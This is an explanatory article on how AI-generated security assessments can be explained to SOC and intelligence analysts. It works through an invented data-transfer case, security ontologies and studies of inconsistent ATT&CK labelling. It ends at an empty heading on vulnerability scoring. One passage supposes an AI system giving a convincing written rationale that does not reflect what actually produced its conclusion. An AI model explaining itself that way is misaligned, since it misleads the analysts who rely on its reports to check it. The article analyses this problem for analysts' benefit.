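# Explaining AI-generated security assessments to analysts: ontologies, answers to "why", and the evidence on whether they help

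## What is an AI-generated security assessment, and what should explaining it achieve?

A security assessment is a conclusion about a threat, together with its likelihood and the grounds for it. For example, it might conclude that a machine is probably compromised or that a particular group is probably behind an attack. Software now produces many such conclusions. Some of it applies rules that people wrote in advance. Statistical detectors score how far an event departs from patterns in past data, and large language models, which generate text, can gather evidence and draft a report. The results can look much alike on an analyst's screen, where each may appear as a sentence, perhaps with a percentage. The analyst has to decide whether to believe it and is accountable for that decision.

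### Who answers to whom

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and handles the alerts that detection software raises. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises. The first job is therefore triage, which means deciding quickly whether an alert is real and needs further work. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the usual division of work. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, triage alerts and pass the harder or more serious cases to Tier 2 for investigation. Tier 3 proactively looks for attackers and handles major incidents, and Tier 4 manages the centre.

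The Tier 1 analyst therefore has to explain both the alerts they escalate and the alerts they close. An escalated alert has to make sense to the colleague who takes it over. A closed alert might get no second look until it turns out to have been an attack, and the analyst then has to explain, perhaps weeks later, why it looked harmless. The people asking may not share the analyst's view of what mattered. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes documented disagreement between analysts and managers over priorities and how well the tools work.

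In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers working inside a SOC built an AI companion that collects evidence from several systems and drafts the triage report. They left the decision to the analyst because it depended on local knowledge that the tools did not have. The analyst still closes the ticket, but relies on evidence the AI selected and a report it drafted.

An intelligence analyst answers to people who usually cannot check an assessment first-hand. *AI and expertise*, by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation: decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them, because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations themselves. In Britain the readers include ministers and senior civil servants, whose decisions can include whether to authorise military activity. *AI and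 Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews and exercises with people across UK government and the intelligence agencies. It concluded that the body producing an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of any AI method behind it. That body must also make the limits of the evidence clear when the AI was used earlier, at the agency that collected the material.

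That duty is becoming harder to fulfil, because the humans who make decisions will have to defend text that no colleague wrote. In April 2026 Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that the CIA claimed to have produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, and that its deputy director predicted "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He also said that humans will go on making the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

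### The case of workstation W7

An invented case makes the problem concrete. Overnight, workstation W7 sends 4 GB of data to an outside address, A. The system concludes "probable data theft". Five facts are on record:

- f1: W7 sent 4 GB to A during the night.
- f2: Someone checked A, and it is not an approved destination.
- f3: There was a login from an unusual country.
- f4: A backup was due to run that night.
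- f5: The user's password appeared in a leak.

The login and the leaked password fit a thief using a stolen account. The backup fits a routine job copying the files to an address that someone had entered in its settings by mistake. f2 records the result of a check. If nobody had looked A up, "not approved" would be a guess.

### Four things "why?" can ask for

The Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2019* (2019) defines an explanation as the answer to the question "Why?" and to the questions that follow it. An analyst who asks why W7 counts as a probable theft may want to know what a term means, which evidence the system used, how the conclusion follows from that evidence, or how reliable the system is. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the other three.

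An analyst first needs to know what the assessment means. "Data theft" could refer only to stealing, or it could cover any unapproved copy, including one of an employee's holiday photographs. "Probable" is also unclear until someone defines it. American intelligence agencies follow a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which defines both "probable" and "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent. The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. But a research note from the National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that the standards left the confidence levels undefined, and that analysts and agencies have drawn the lines between them inconsistently. "High confidence" may therefore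 mean different things in two agencies' reports.

One remedy is an ontology, a formal statement of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules that hold among them, in a form that both people and machines can read. An ontology often defines the types of entries in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as things linked by named relations, such as (W7, *sent data to*, A). Security teams also have a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts behaviour into tactics (the attacker's aims) and techniques (how the attacker pursues them).

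Provenance is the record of which evidence the system used and which steps produced the result. In the W7 case, the analyst will want to know whether the system had the backup schedule. If it didn't, the obvious next step is to read the schedule, and if it did but gave the schedule little weight, the analyst should ask about the weight. Provenance also covers the quality of each item of evidence. A password that leaked last week would produce f5, but so would one that leaked six years ago and has since been changed. ODNI sets much the same requirements for human authors, who must describe what affects the credibility of their sources, including age and possible deception, and must keep the underlying information distinct from their own assumptions and judgements.

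Logic can sometimes settle how the conclusion follows. Facts and rules entail a statement when the statement must be true if they are all true. For example, f1 and f2, together with the rule that any transfer to a destination that is not approved is an unapproved transfer, entail that W7 made an unapproved transfer. Builders of reasoning software call those two facts and that rule a justification, meaning a set of facts and rules that entails the conclusion but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. The justification does not include the foreign login, because the conclusion follows without it.

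We cannot conclude in this way that somebody stole the data, because all five facts could also be true of a misdirected backup. A rule may still label facts like these "probable data theft". The label then does follow from the facts, but only because someone chose to write that rule, so the analyst has to judge whether the rule is any good.

Many systems have no such rule to show. For a statistical detector, the explanation is often a feature attribution, which divides the model's score among its inputs to show how much each raised or lowered it. For example, the 4 GB might have raised the score a lot and the scheduled backup lowered it slightly. A language model can supply a generated rationale, which is text it writes to explain its answer. That text may or may not describe what produced the answer.

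Nothing in the W7 file can establish the system's reliability. To judge that, the analyst needs to know how often its past assessments of "probable data theft" on similar machines were correct. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, makes a related distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* between explaining how an organisation governs a system and explaining what happened in a particular decision. Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting information in layers, with an assessment that a non-technical reader can follow and details of system performance available on request. The decision-makers they studied generally had more confidence in AI for identifying events than for determining causes, and were more willing to accept an AI-derived insight when an interpretable non-AI source supported it. This suggests they would accept f1 from a machine fairly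 readily but want much more support before accepting "theft".

Showing a percentage on the screen does not settle the matter either. In CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves*, Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham says that his team, based on its modelling of human decisions, proposed accepting an AI recommendation without another source only when the system's confidence exceeds 94 per cent. Because the figure comes from a model, a SOC would be unwise to adopt it as a threshold, but it is far above what most people would take "probable" to mean.

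### True, faithful and convincing

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the conclusion. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with whether the conclusion is true or whether the explanation is convincing, but any of the three can occur without the others.

Suppose somebody did steal the files from W7. The system's written explanation focuses on the foreign login and the leaked password, and the analyst finds it persuasive, but the score came almost entirely from the size of the transfer. The explanation is unfaithful, even though it is convincing and the conclusion is true. Next month the system may miss a small theft through a stolen account, which will surprise the analyst, who thinks logins heavily affect the score.

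Now suppose that the backup was the cause. The system accurately reports that it raised the alert because of f1 and f2 and never read the backup schedule. This explanation is faithful even though the conclusion is false, and it is very useful because it shows the analyst that the backup schedule still needs checking. A true conclusion could also come with an accurate printout of four hundred numerical weights, which would be faithful but would convince nobody.

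Over-reliance means accepting a system's conclusion when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that makes every conclusion more persuasive will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Whether that does more good than harm depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious the resulting mistakes are. Analysts need explanations that persuade them more when the conclusion is right than when it is wrong.

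In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff (2026) of the National Intelligence University argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that existing tradecraft offers no way to validate a machine's judgement. Her essay includes no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Withholding explanations would not remove the problem. *AI and senior managers*, a guide from the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), warns that people fill the gap with their own beliefs, hunches and expectations. An analyst who sees only "probable data theft" beside a leaked password can invent an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to how the system reached its assessment.

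### Explanation as common ground

CREST, which the UK's security and intelligence agencies help to fund, also supported *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2021), a study of what explanation is for. It treats explanation as a process in which an explainer and an explainee establish and maintain common ground. They have to agree on which features of a situation deserve attention and why those features are relevant. Either party may be a person. An analyst who is the explainee when using the software becomes the explainer when briefing a minister, and may need a different explanation for that briefing.

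CREST's summary of the report describes three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that typically occur together, such as night-time transfers and unusual logins. A belief explains why they occur together, for example that someone with a stolen password is copying files. A policy justifies the belief and links it to action, so the analyst disconnects W7 and telephones its user.

Two people can agree on the features and still disagree about what they mean. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, show this with material from an exercise for intelligence analysts. Reports describe boxes moving by yacht and van, with contents listed variously as machine parts, electricals and shoeboxes of white powder. Two analysts can read the same words and disagree because one of them believes that "machine parts" and "electricals" are cover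 for the powder. The explainer then has to bring out that belief rather than point to the words again, and may also want action on it, such as a request for forensic reports on the boxes already recovered.

Baber and colleagues allow the explainee to argue back. Their model has each side either aligning with the other or challenging it, over the features or over their relevance. Applied to W7, it gives four kinds of exchange:

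| | Aligning | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The system points to the transfer and the unapproved address | The analyst asks why the backup is missing |
| Relevance | The system gives the reason that connects them: someone is using the leaked password | The analyst asks whether the conclusion would stand if A were an approved address |

They find that developers have paid less attention to the right-hand column. One display for stock-market surveillance shows traders the features behind an alert but doesn't let them question the beliefs that led to it. A loan-underwriting display does better because it lists each rule and whether the application passed, but it is unclear whether a user could ask what would happen if the applicant changed an answer.

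The 2021 report draws five guidelines from the framework:

1. An explanation should include relevant causes, ones that are plausible and that could directly affect the event or account for most of it.
2. It should include relevant features, chosen with the goals of both explainer and explainee in view.
3. It should suit its audience: what they already understand, and what they want from it.
4. It should be interactive and involve the explainee.
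5. Where necessary it should be actionable, giving the explainee something to use in present or future work.

The 2022 paper adds that an explanation should make clear what kind of relevance it offers (a statistical pattern, a cause or a course of action) and that the people who receive it should be able to test it with counter-examples.

The guideline on causes is the hardest for a statistical detector to meet. Baber and colleagues point out that machine-built models tend to rest on correlation, distance or similarity, and that a person may read a cause into them. For example, a detector may have learned that large night-time transfers are associated with theft without having any representation of a thief. The cause then has to come from the analyst or from knowledge recorded separately.

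Interaction also takes time, so the two settings allow for different amounts of it. A team drafting one assessment for a minister has reason to question the software at length. A Tier 1 analyst facing thousands of alerts can do that for only a handful, so most explanations in a SOC will have to be understandable at a glance, with longer exchanges reserved for alerts like W7's.

The guidelines are supported by arguments from a framework and from earlier research on how people explain things to each other. The 2022 paper also describes one experiment, in which people managed road traffic using a computer's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Users often failed to notice when the computer had picked a different slip road from the one they had picked, or had misread the traffic graph. The experiment did not test whether explanations that follow the guidelines would have helped them notice.

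## How does an ontology fix what the system and the analyst mean?

An ontology fixes what a term means by stating the conditions under which it applies. Builders usually write it in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. A program called a reasoner then works out what follows from the definitions and the recorded facts. Analysts can read the same definitions, so if the system seems to use "suspicious" differently than they do, they can check how the ontology defines it.

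### A small ontology for W7

The W7 case needs three basic classes, or kinds of thing: Machine, Destination and DataTransfer. Destination has two subclasses, ApprovedDestination and UnapprovedDestination. Relations connect members of these classes to each other and to values such as numbers. The individuals, or particular things in the case, are the workstation W7, the address A and the transfer t1. The transfer needs its own name because a direct link from W7 to A would leave nowhere to record the 4 GB or the time of day.

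The facts f1 and f2 now become six statements:

- t1 is a DataTransfer
- t1 hasSource W7
- t1 hasDestination A
- t1 volumeInGB 4
- t1 timeOfDay night
- A is an UnapprovedDestination

The first five come from f1 and the last from f2. In the ontology, every transfer also has exactly one destination and one volume, so a copy sent to two addresses counts as two transfers.

Next comes a definition. In the notation of description logic, the branch of logic behind OWL, it reads:

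SuspiciousTransfer ≡ DataTransfer ⊓ ∃hasDestination.UnapprovedDestination ⊓ ∃volumeInGB.[≥ 1]

In words, a suspicious transfer is a data transfer that has an unapproved destination and a volume of at least 1 GB. The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "has at least one". The 1 GB threshold is invented, and a real SOC would have to choose and justify its own.

The reasoner can now derive that t1 is a SuspiciousTransfer, although nobody entered that fact, because t1 is a data transfer, its destination is A, A is unapproved, and 4 is at least 1. The symbol ≡ makes the definition work in the other direction too. If an analyst records only that t2 is a suspicious transfer, the reasoner can infer that t2 went to some unapproved destination, but not which one.

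So far, A can be both approved and unapproved. A disjointness rule prevents this by stating that ApprovedDestination and UnapprovedDestination have no members in common. Suppose the SOC imports the addresses in the backup software's settings as approved destinations. If the transfer was a misdirected backup, A is among them. A then belongs to both classes, and the reasoner reports that the ontology and its data are inconsistent. Without the rule, the conflict would go unnoticed. The report does not show which entry is wrong, but it prompts someone to check the backup settings, where they can find the answer. *Structuring Security* (Lourenço, Adão and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security ontologies, recommends disjointness statements because they strengthen reasoning and help software check the ontology.

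An ontology's builder can easily add too many rules saying that two categories never overlap. For example, a builder might declare that no backup is a suspicious transfer, but a backup sent to the wrong address is both.

### Two meanings of "exfiltration"

Security staff use "exfiltration" to mean both any movement of data out of an organisation and the theft of data. The ontology can give each meaning its own class. An OutwardTransfer is a data transfer from a machine inside the organisation to a destination outside it. A DataTheft is an outward transfer that a person makes in order to take data they have no right to take. The table applies these definitions, and that of SuspiciousTransfer, to t1 and to three other events whose circumstances are fully known.

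| Event | OutwardTransfer | SuspiciousTransfer | DataTheft |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1, as recorded | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| A 4 GB backup to an approved outside store | Yes | No | No |
| A 4 GB backup sent to an unapproved address by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder copies 5 MB of customer records to an unapproved server | Yes | No | Yes |

If the SOC defines exfiltration as OutwardTransfer, t1 is exfiltration, but so is every off-site backup, and a manager who reads the word as "theft" misreads it. If the SOC defines it as DataTheft, the definition rules out both backups, and the size of a transfer no longer determines whether it is exfiltration. The reasoner then leaves t1 unclassified, because the five facts don't include who started the transfer or whether they had the right to. Either definition would work, provided the detector and the person reading its output use the same one.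 MITRE ATT&CK uses the theft meaning, describing its Exfiltration tactic as an adversary trying to steal data. A product that puts this label on every large outbound transfer therefore implies theft when it has detected only a large transfer.

The last row of the table shows that a clear definition can still exclude a real theft. The intruder's 5 MB copy falls below the threshold for a SuspiciousTransfer, so a SOC that relied on that definition alone would miss it.

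### Lists, taxonomies and ontologies

A list of terms, such as a glossary or a ticket's drop-down menu, lets software find every record tagged with a given term. A search for "exfiltration" will miss t1 if nobody tagged it, or if somebody tagged it "data theft".

A taxonomy arranges the terms in a hierarchy. If SuspiciousTransfer sits under DataTransfer, a search for data transfers also returns the suspicious ones, and whatever holds for all data transfers holds for them too. A person still has to classify t1. An ontology adds the relations, definitions and constraints that let the reasoner classify t1 by itself and detect that A is in two places at once.

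The names that authors give their work don't reliably show which of these they have built. In *The Security Assessment Domain*, De Franco Rosa, Bonacin and Jino (2017) found papers that used "taxonomy" to mean a glossary, a plain list of concepts or a hierarchy. Buyers can test a claim that a product contains an ontology by asking to see one fact that the product derived from it.

The difference matters most when someone has to combine data. In *IAO-Intel* (2013), Smith, Malyuta and colleagues described a vocabulary they were building for US Army intelligence. They gave the example of two large bodies of data, one about chemicals and one about making explosives. A separate list of terms for each helps people search it, but to search both together, someone has to write a third list, and then another when data on the financing of explosives is added. If both bodies of data use ontologies built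 on common principles, the builders can define the new terms from the old ones without relabeling the existing data.

### What a missing entry means

Suppose nobody had looked A up, so f2 is missing. The SOC's list of approved destinations contains B, C and D. A database query for transfers to addresses not on the list would return t1, because the query treats a missing entry as false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. It suits an airline's passenger list, where anyone not listed has no seat.

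OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement is unknown if the facts neither entail nor contradict it. A may be missing from the list because it is unapproved, or because someone approved it and nobody has entered it yet. The reasoner therefore classifies t1 as neither suspicious nor harmless.

This surprises people who are used to databases, but a careful analyst treats evidence the same way, and does not conclude that A is unapproved just because there is no report that A is approved.

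A SOC that trusts its list can close it by adding three statements:

1. The approved destinations are exactly B, C and D.
2. Every destination is either approved or unapproved.
3. A is a different thing from B, from C and from D.

The third statement is needed because OWL allows two names to refer to one thing, which is common with computers. For example, A could be the numerical address of the server listed as B. With all three statements, the reasoner derives that A is unapproved and t1 is suspicious, and f2 is no longer needed.

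The conclusion then depends on the list being complete. If the network team approves a new storage provider on Monday but doesn't update the list until Friday, every large transfer to that provider on Wednesday will count as suspicious. A SOC can instead leave the ontology open and run a separate closed-world check, using a database query or SHACL, the W3C's language for checking that data has the required form. With either method, the SOC's screens should distinguish "someone checked A and it is not approved" from "A was not on the list when it was last updated", because an analyst can act on the first but needs to phone someone before acting on the second.

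### Testing an ontology with analysts' questions

Competency questions are questions that an ontology's builders collect from its future users and that the finished ontology has to be able to answer. Cyber Ontology Foundry, a project that develops open ontologies for cyber security, uses them to guide development, and Lourenço and colleagues recommend them for evaluation. Four questions show how the small W7 ontology does:

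| Analyst's question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which machines sent at least 1 GB to an unapproved destination overnight? | W7 |
| Who started the transfer? | No answer, because no fact names anyone |
| Was a backup due on W7 that night? | No way to ask, because there is no class for scheduled jobs |
| Was the leaked password still valid? | No way to ask, because there is no class for passwords and no relation for dates |

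The ontology can represent the answers to the first two questions, although the SOC can answer only one of them. It has a place for the person who made a transfer, because the definition of DataTheft needs one, but the SOC doesn't know who that person was. It might find out by interviewing the user, but not by improving the ontology.

For the backup question, the fault is in the ontology. Fact f4 is on record, but the ontology has no terms for it, so the system cannot use the one fact that points towards an innocent explanation. The builder has to add a class ScheduledJob and relations for the machine the job runs on and the time it is due. The password question needs similar additions, but even then the system could not answer it, because f5 does not include the date of the leak.

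Writing out the questions before building the ontology takes little effort and reveals these gaps while they are easy to fix. It reveals only gaps that somebody thought to ask about, so it makes sense to take the questions from old tickets, particularly from cases that the SOC first got wrong.

### The vocabularies that security teams already have

Few teams start from nothing. Four public resources cover much of the ground, and each represents something different.

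| Resource | What it represents | Version | Use in the W7 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX | Threat information that organisations exchange, such as indicators, malware, threat actors and observations | 2.1, an OASIS standard since 2021 | An "observed data" object for the transfer |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attackers' tactics and techniques | 18 appeared in October 2025; MITRE usually publishes two versions a year | The Exfiltration tactic, if this was theft |
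| MITRE D3FEND | Defensive techniques and the digital objects they act on | 1.0 appeared in January 2025, followed by 1.x updates | Analysis of how much data a user transfers |
| Unified Cyber Ontology (UCO) | The objects and actions that cyber investigations deal with, such as files, accounts, devices and connections | 1.x series | The workstation, the account and the connection |

STIX is a message format that lets one organisation send another a description of an attack and a statement of confidence in it, but it doesn't define terms in a way that would let a reasoner derive new facts. ATT&CK is closest to a taxonomy. It groups techniques under tactics, and people applying its labels don't always agree on which one fits. MITRE publishes D3FEND in OWL, and the UCO project does the same with its ontology, so a reasoner can work with either. D3FEND links attacks to defences through the things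 both involve. For example, it links an attack technique that produces outbound network traffic to the defensive techniques that inspect such traffic.

The four overlap, but somebody has to write the mappings between them. A SOC might, for example, receive an indicator in STIX, label the behaviour with ATT&CK, look up a defence in D3FEND and store the evidence in UCO's terms. Research systems combine some of them. Lourenço and colleagues describe Fronesis, which maps digital traces to ATT&CK tactics to reconstruct an ongoing attack, and NORIA-O, an ontology of network incidents that reuses UCO and several other ontologies. Because ATT&CK changes often, a stored label should carry the ATT&CK version number. Otherwise an analyst who reads the label two years later may look it up after it has been redefined or withdrawn.

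### A common foundation for intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have to combine data about ships, people, payments and computers. No single security vocabulary covers all of these, so the agencies build ontologies in layers. The top layer is Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), an international standard (ISO/IEC 21838-2) that contains only very general categories. It mainly divides things that persist through time, such as W7, from processes that unfold in time, such as t1. It also has categories for things that depend on something else for their existence, such as roles. Something has a role because of its circumstances rather than its physical make-up.

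Roles would improve the W7 ontology. The organisation can grant an address approval and later withdraw it, so "approved" is not a lasting property of the address. If approval is a role that A has between two dates, the system can represent that A was approved in March but not in April. With the simple classes used above, the system would report a contradiction.

The middle layer is the Common Core Ontologies (CCO), eleven ontologies that add more specific terms that many fields share, such as agent and information content entity. Specialists define their domain terms under these. Slides from GSAW (2024), a workshop on satellite ground systems, list domain ontologies for spacecraft, sensors and undersea warfare, among others.

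Gambini (2024), *Federal agencies adopt resource developed by UB ontologists*, reports that chief data officers in the US Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed early that year to use BFO and CCO as "baseline standards for formal DOD and IC ontology" (IC is the intelligence community). According to CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data*, the decision followed recommendations from a joint working group that the two communities had chartered in April 2023. Both sources have an interest in the ontologies, since Gambini's article comes from the University at Buffalo, where BFO's leading developer, the philosopher Barry Smith, teaches, and CUBRC develops CCO. However, Daily Nous' *Department of Defense Adopts a Philosopher's Applied Ontology* quotes from the memorandum on the decision.

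The decision sets the starting point only for formal ontologies that agencies build, and does not show that their existing databases follow it. CCO also does not yet appear to be an IEEE standard, since its project site, Common Core Ontologies, describes a formal review within an IEEE standards project that began in 2022. *The Common Core Ontologies* (2024) acknowledges that CCO's documentation has been "comparatively minimal", so newcomers may find CCO hard to learn.

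Agreement on a foundation has not yet made the ontologies built on it interoperable. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026), a paper for the International Semantic Web Conference in late October 2026, analyses more than 60 public ontologies and describes interoperability among them as a major challenge. The 2026 programme of STIDS, a conference on semantic technology for intelligence, defence and security, lists a talk on mapping D3FEND to CCO and describes it as early work.

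### Events and reports of events

Smith and colleagues built IAO-Intel around a distinction between things in the world and the reports, images and records about them. They found official military vocabularies that confused the two. One Army data model defined "CoverConcealment" as information about geographical features that give protection from attack or observation, when the cover is the feature itself, such as a hill. A computer that followed the definition literally would count five reports about one hill as five pieces of cover.

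They correct this with three definitions. A geographical feature has a CoverRole when someone uses it for protection from attack or observation. CoverConcealment is a geographical feature with that role. CoverConcealmentInformation is an information artefact, such as a report or a map, linked to CoverConcealment by the relation is-about.

The same mistake is easy to make with W7. If the firewall and the workstation's own software each log the transfer, a system that treats records as events will count it twice and report that 8 GB left the building. IAO-Intel also separates information content from the physical objects that carry it, since copying an email creates a new carrier with the same content. This distinction helps with f5. If the list of leaked passwords turns up on ten websites, the ten copies may all carry the content of one original list. If so, they are one source, and counting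 them as ten would mislead the analyst.

The system's own conclusion needs the same treatment. If the software adds a new member of the class DataTheft to the knowledge graph, it records a theft as fact and loses the qualifier "probable". It should instead add an assessment about t1, with a proposed classification, likelihood, author and date. The graph can then also hold a colleague's assessment that t1 was a misdirected backup without becoming inconsistent, because both assessments exist even though at most one is right.

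A careful framework can still inherit confused terms from its sources. For example, IAO-Intel's sample categories include "Confidence Level", taken from military doctrine, with values from "Highly Likely" to "Highly Unlikely". Those values express likelihood, which ODNI's standards distinguish from confidence.

The paper makes a strong case for the distinction, but it reports on a draft. Its authors planned to measure how often users asked for new terms and used existing ones, but acknowledged that these counts would not be definitive. They give no results on whether analysts found or understood anything faster.

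### What surveys of security ontologies have found

The 2017 survey by de Franco Rosa, Bonacin and Jino identified 138 papers and selected 80, of which 47 presented ontologies, 22 presented taxonomies and 11 were earlier surveys. Most of the ontologies were designed to describe a field, such as risk management or software testing. The survey found too little work on reusing knowledge, automating processes, widening the coverage of assessments and sharing information securely. It also cites a 2013 study by Ramanauskaite and colleagues, which concluded that existing ontologies covered at most a third of the content of security standards.

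*A Survey of Security Assessment Ontologies* (de Franco Rosa and Jino, 2017), a companion paper on the 47 ontologies, reports that some of them confused key concepts, including vulnerability, weakness, exploit and risk, even though ontologies are meant to prevent such confusion. Writing a definition in OWL makes it precise, but other people may still define the term differently.

Eight years later, in October 2025, Lourenço and colleagues made largely the same complaints in a review of 73 papers across eight areas of security. They named the lack of formal evaluation as the most pressing problem. Few ontologies had been thoroughly checked to see whether they were logically consistent, supported the intended reasoning or worked outside the project that produced them. They also summarise a 2020 review by Rivadeneira and colleagues, which found much the same among 50 ontologies.

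Security ontologies are hard to reuse because many are unpublished and the field has no shared repository comparable to BioPortal, where biomedical researchers publish theirs. The survey compares fourteen works on incident handling and forensics and marks one as publicly available. It also finds that ontologies in this area handle uncertainty poorly and do little to track causes. An analyst looking at W7 needs help with both, because they must judge how likely it is that a thief, rather than a backup, caused the transfer.

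The surveys cover published research, so they cannot show how good the ontologies in commercial products are. Lourenço and colleagues also examined only about three studies per topic. They left out seven of the fifteen areas in their classification, including identity and access management, which would cover W7's foreign login. Their findings are better evidence of common weaknesses than of exact rates.

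### What an ontology costs

Building an ontology takes both subject experts and logic experts, and the work tends to grow. Lourenço and colleagues describe a privacy ontology that went from 38 concepts to 63 between versions, and a system for live risk management that needed more than 2,500 rules. A later project in the same line of work switched to a different rule language because time-critical use required faster reasoning.

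The ontology needs upkeep for as long as the system is in use, because new attack techniques appear, approved destinations change, and new versions of each outside vocabulary come out. One project in the survey links ATT&CK techniques to known software flaws, but people still added the flaws by hand.

Correcting an old definition can cause more trouble than adding a new one. Smith and colleagues point out that data labelled under the old definition no longer matches data labelled under the new one. Relabelling it costs money and can break the work of third parties who relied on the old labels. If a SOC lowers its threshold for a suspicious transfer from 1 GB to 100 MB, a chart of suspicious transfers will jump that month even if activity on the network hasn't changed. Smith and colleagues recommend developing all the ontologies together from the start, which is reasonable advice for an army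 but of little use to a SOC that buys its tools from several vendors.

Even a good ontology will lack a specific class for some events. Suppose an employee pastes confidential design notes into a public AI chatbot that the company has approved for general use but not for confidential material. The ontology cannot express approval that covers only some material. Smith and colleagues planned a channel through which users could report errors and request new terms. That is the right long-term answer, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to close the ticket today. OWL at least lets the analyst record the event as just a DataTransfer, which is vague but true. But if the ticket form requires a choice from a menu of specific incident types, the analyst will probably pick whichever seems nearest.

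## Does a shared vocabulary lead to shared meaning in practice?

Makers of detection products attach MITRE ATT&CK labels to nearly every rule they write, so ATT&CK is a good test of whether people who share terms also use them the same way. The standard system for scoring software flaws and the words intelligence analysts use for likelihood are older vocabularies that offer further tests.

### How three products label the same threats

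Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. All three rely largely on rules, which are search queries that analysts write to catch known kinds of behaviour. Analysts typically also use their own judgement to choose which ATT&CK techniques to label each rule with. The researchers used the rule sets from October 2022, which included 867 labelled rules from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic.

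To find rules aimed at the same threat, they searched the rule descriptions for the names of malware, attacker groups, campaigns and software flaws, and checked the matches by hand. They found 191 named threats, 37 of which appeared in the rule descriptions of at least two products.

The products agreed on 37 of the 296 technique labels attached to those threats, or 12.5 per cent. No two products shared a label for 19 of the threats, and the labels matched completely for only one. For the nine threats that appeared in all three rule sets, the products agreed on 4 of 141 labels. For the attacker group FIN7, Splunk's rules were labelled with nine techniques, Elastic's with three and Carbon Black's with two, with no overlap.

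These figures probably overstate how much the vendors disagree about what the terms mean. A group like FIN7 does many things, so one vendor may have written a rule for one of its habits and another vendor a rule for a different habit, and both may have labelled their rules correctly. The stronger evidence comes from rules that detect the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
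|---|---|---|---|
| Running nslookup with certain options | Not compared | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Application Layer Protocol |
| A trick that the Meterpreter attack tool uses to borrow another user's access | Access Token Manipulation | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Create or Modify System Process | Access Token Manipulation |
| Exploiting the flaw CVE-2021-4034 to gain higher privileges | Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; Hijack Execution Flow |

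The nslookup program looks up internet addresses. Attackers can hide messages in these lookups to send instructions to a machine or get data out of it. The Splunk and Elastic rules are nearly identical, except that Splunk's covers one more option. But Elastic files its rule under the tactic "command and control", and Splunk under "exfiltration". If someone ran this command on W7, an analyst using Elastic would think an intruder was trying to control the machine, while one using Splunk would think the intruder was trying to steal data. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable because ATT&CK's descriptions are general enough to fit either.

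The Meterpreter rules show the same problem more directly. An example command in Splunk's documentation would set off all three products' rules, but the analyst would see different techniques depending on the product.

Labels also vary within a single company. Carbon Black has two rules for the NotPetya malware, and any event that triggers the narrower rule also triggers the broader one. Yet the broader rule has an extra label, for stealing passwords from the operating system. Differences in how vendors assign labels therefore can't fully explain the variation.

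### Whether the variation matters

When the researchers presented their results to MITRE, one staff member replied that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be positive. MITRE's staff said that people evaluating products should look in detail at what each one detects, instead of relying on how many techniques it claims to cover.

Virkud and colleagues partly agree. They think varied labels are unlikely to cause trouble when experienced professionals use ATT&CK to explain an alert. Their main objection is to "coverage", the share of ATT&CK techniques for which a product has at least one rule. Vendors advertise this figure, and customers use it to choose products. The three products covered between 48 and 55 per cent of techniques. For Splunk and Elastic, coverage fell to about a quarter when the researchers counted only the rules that the vendors rated as high risk. A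 cyber-risk company told them that its customers took 90 per cent coverage to mean "90% secure". Two products can also label nearly identical rules differently, one as exfiltration and the other as command and control, so a buyer can't safely compare the two vendors' percentages.

The claim about experienced professionals is plausible, but the study did not test it on analysts. An experienced analyst can open the rule, see that it only matches nslookup, and treat the label as a suggestion. A junior Tier 1 analyst with a long queue of alerts may only have time to read the label, and so may be more easily misled.

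The percentages describe rule sets from 2022 and may have changed since. The study also covers only products that monitor individual computers, chosen partly because their rules were available to inspect. ATT&CK has since grown. The version that Virkud and colleagues used had 191 techniques. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) used a 2025 version with 211. In October 2025, version 18 replaced ATT&CK's short notes on detection with structured strategies that link each technique to observable behaviour. This might help vendors converge, but they still have to label their own rules, and a longer catalogue gives them more labels to choose from.

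### Scoring the same vulnerability

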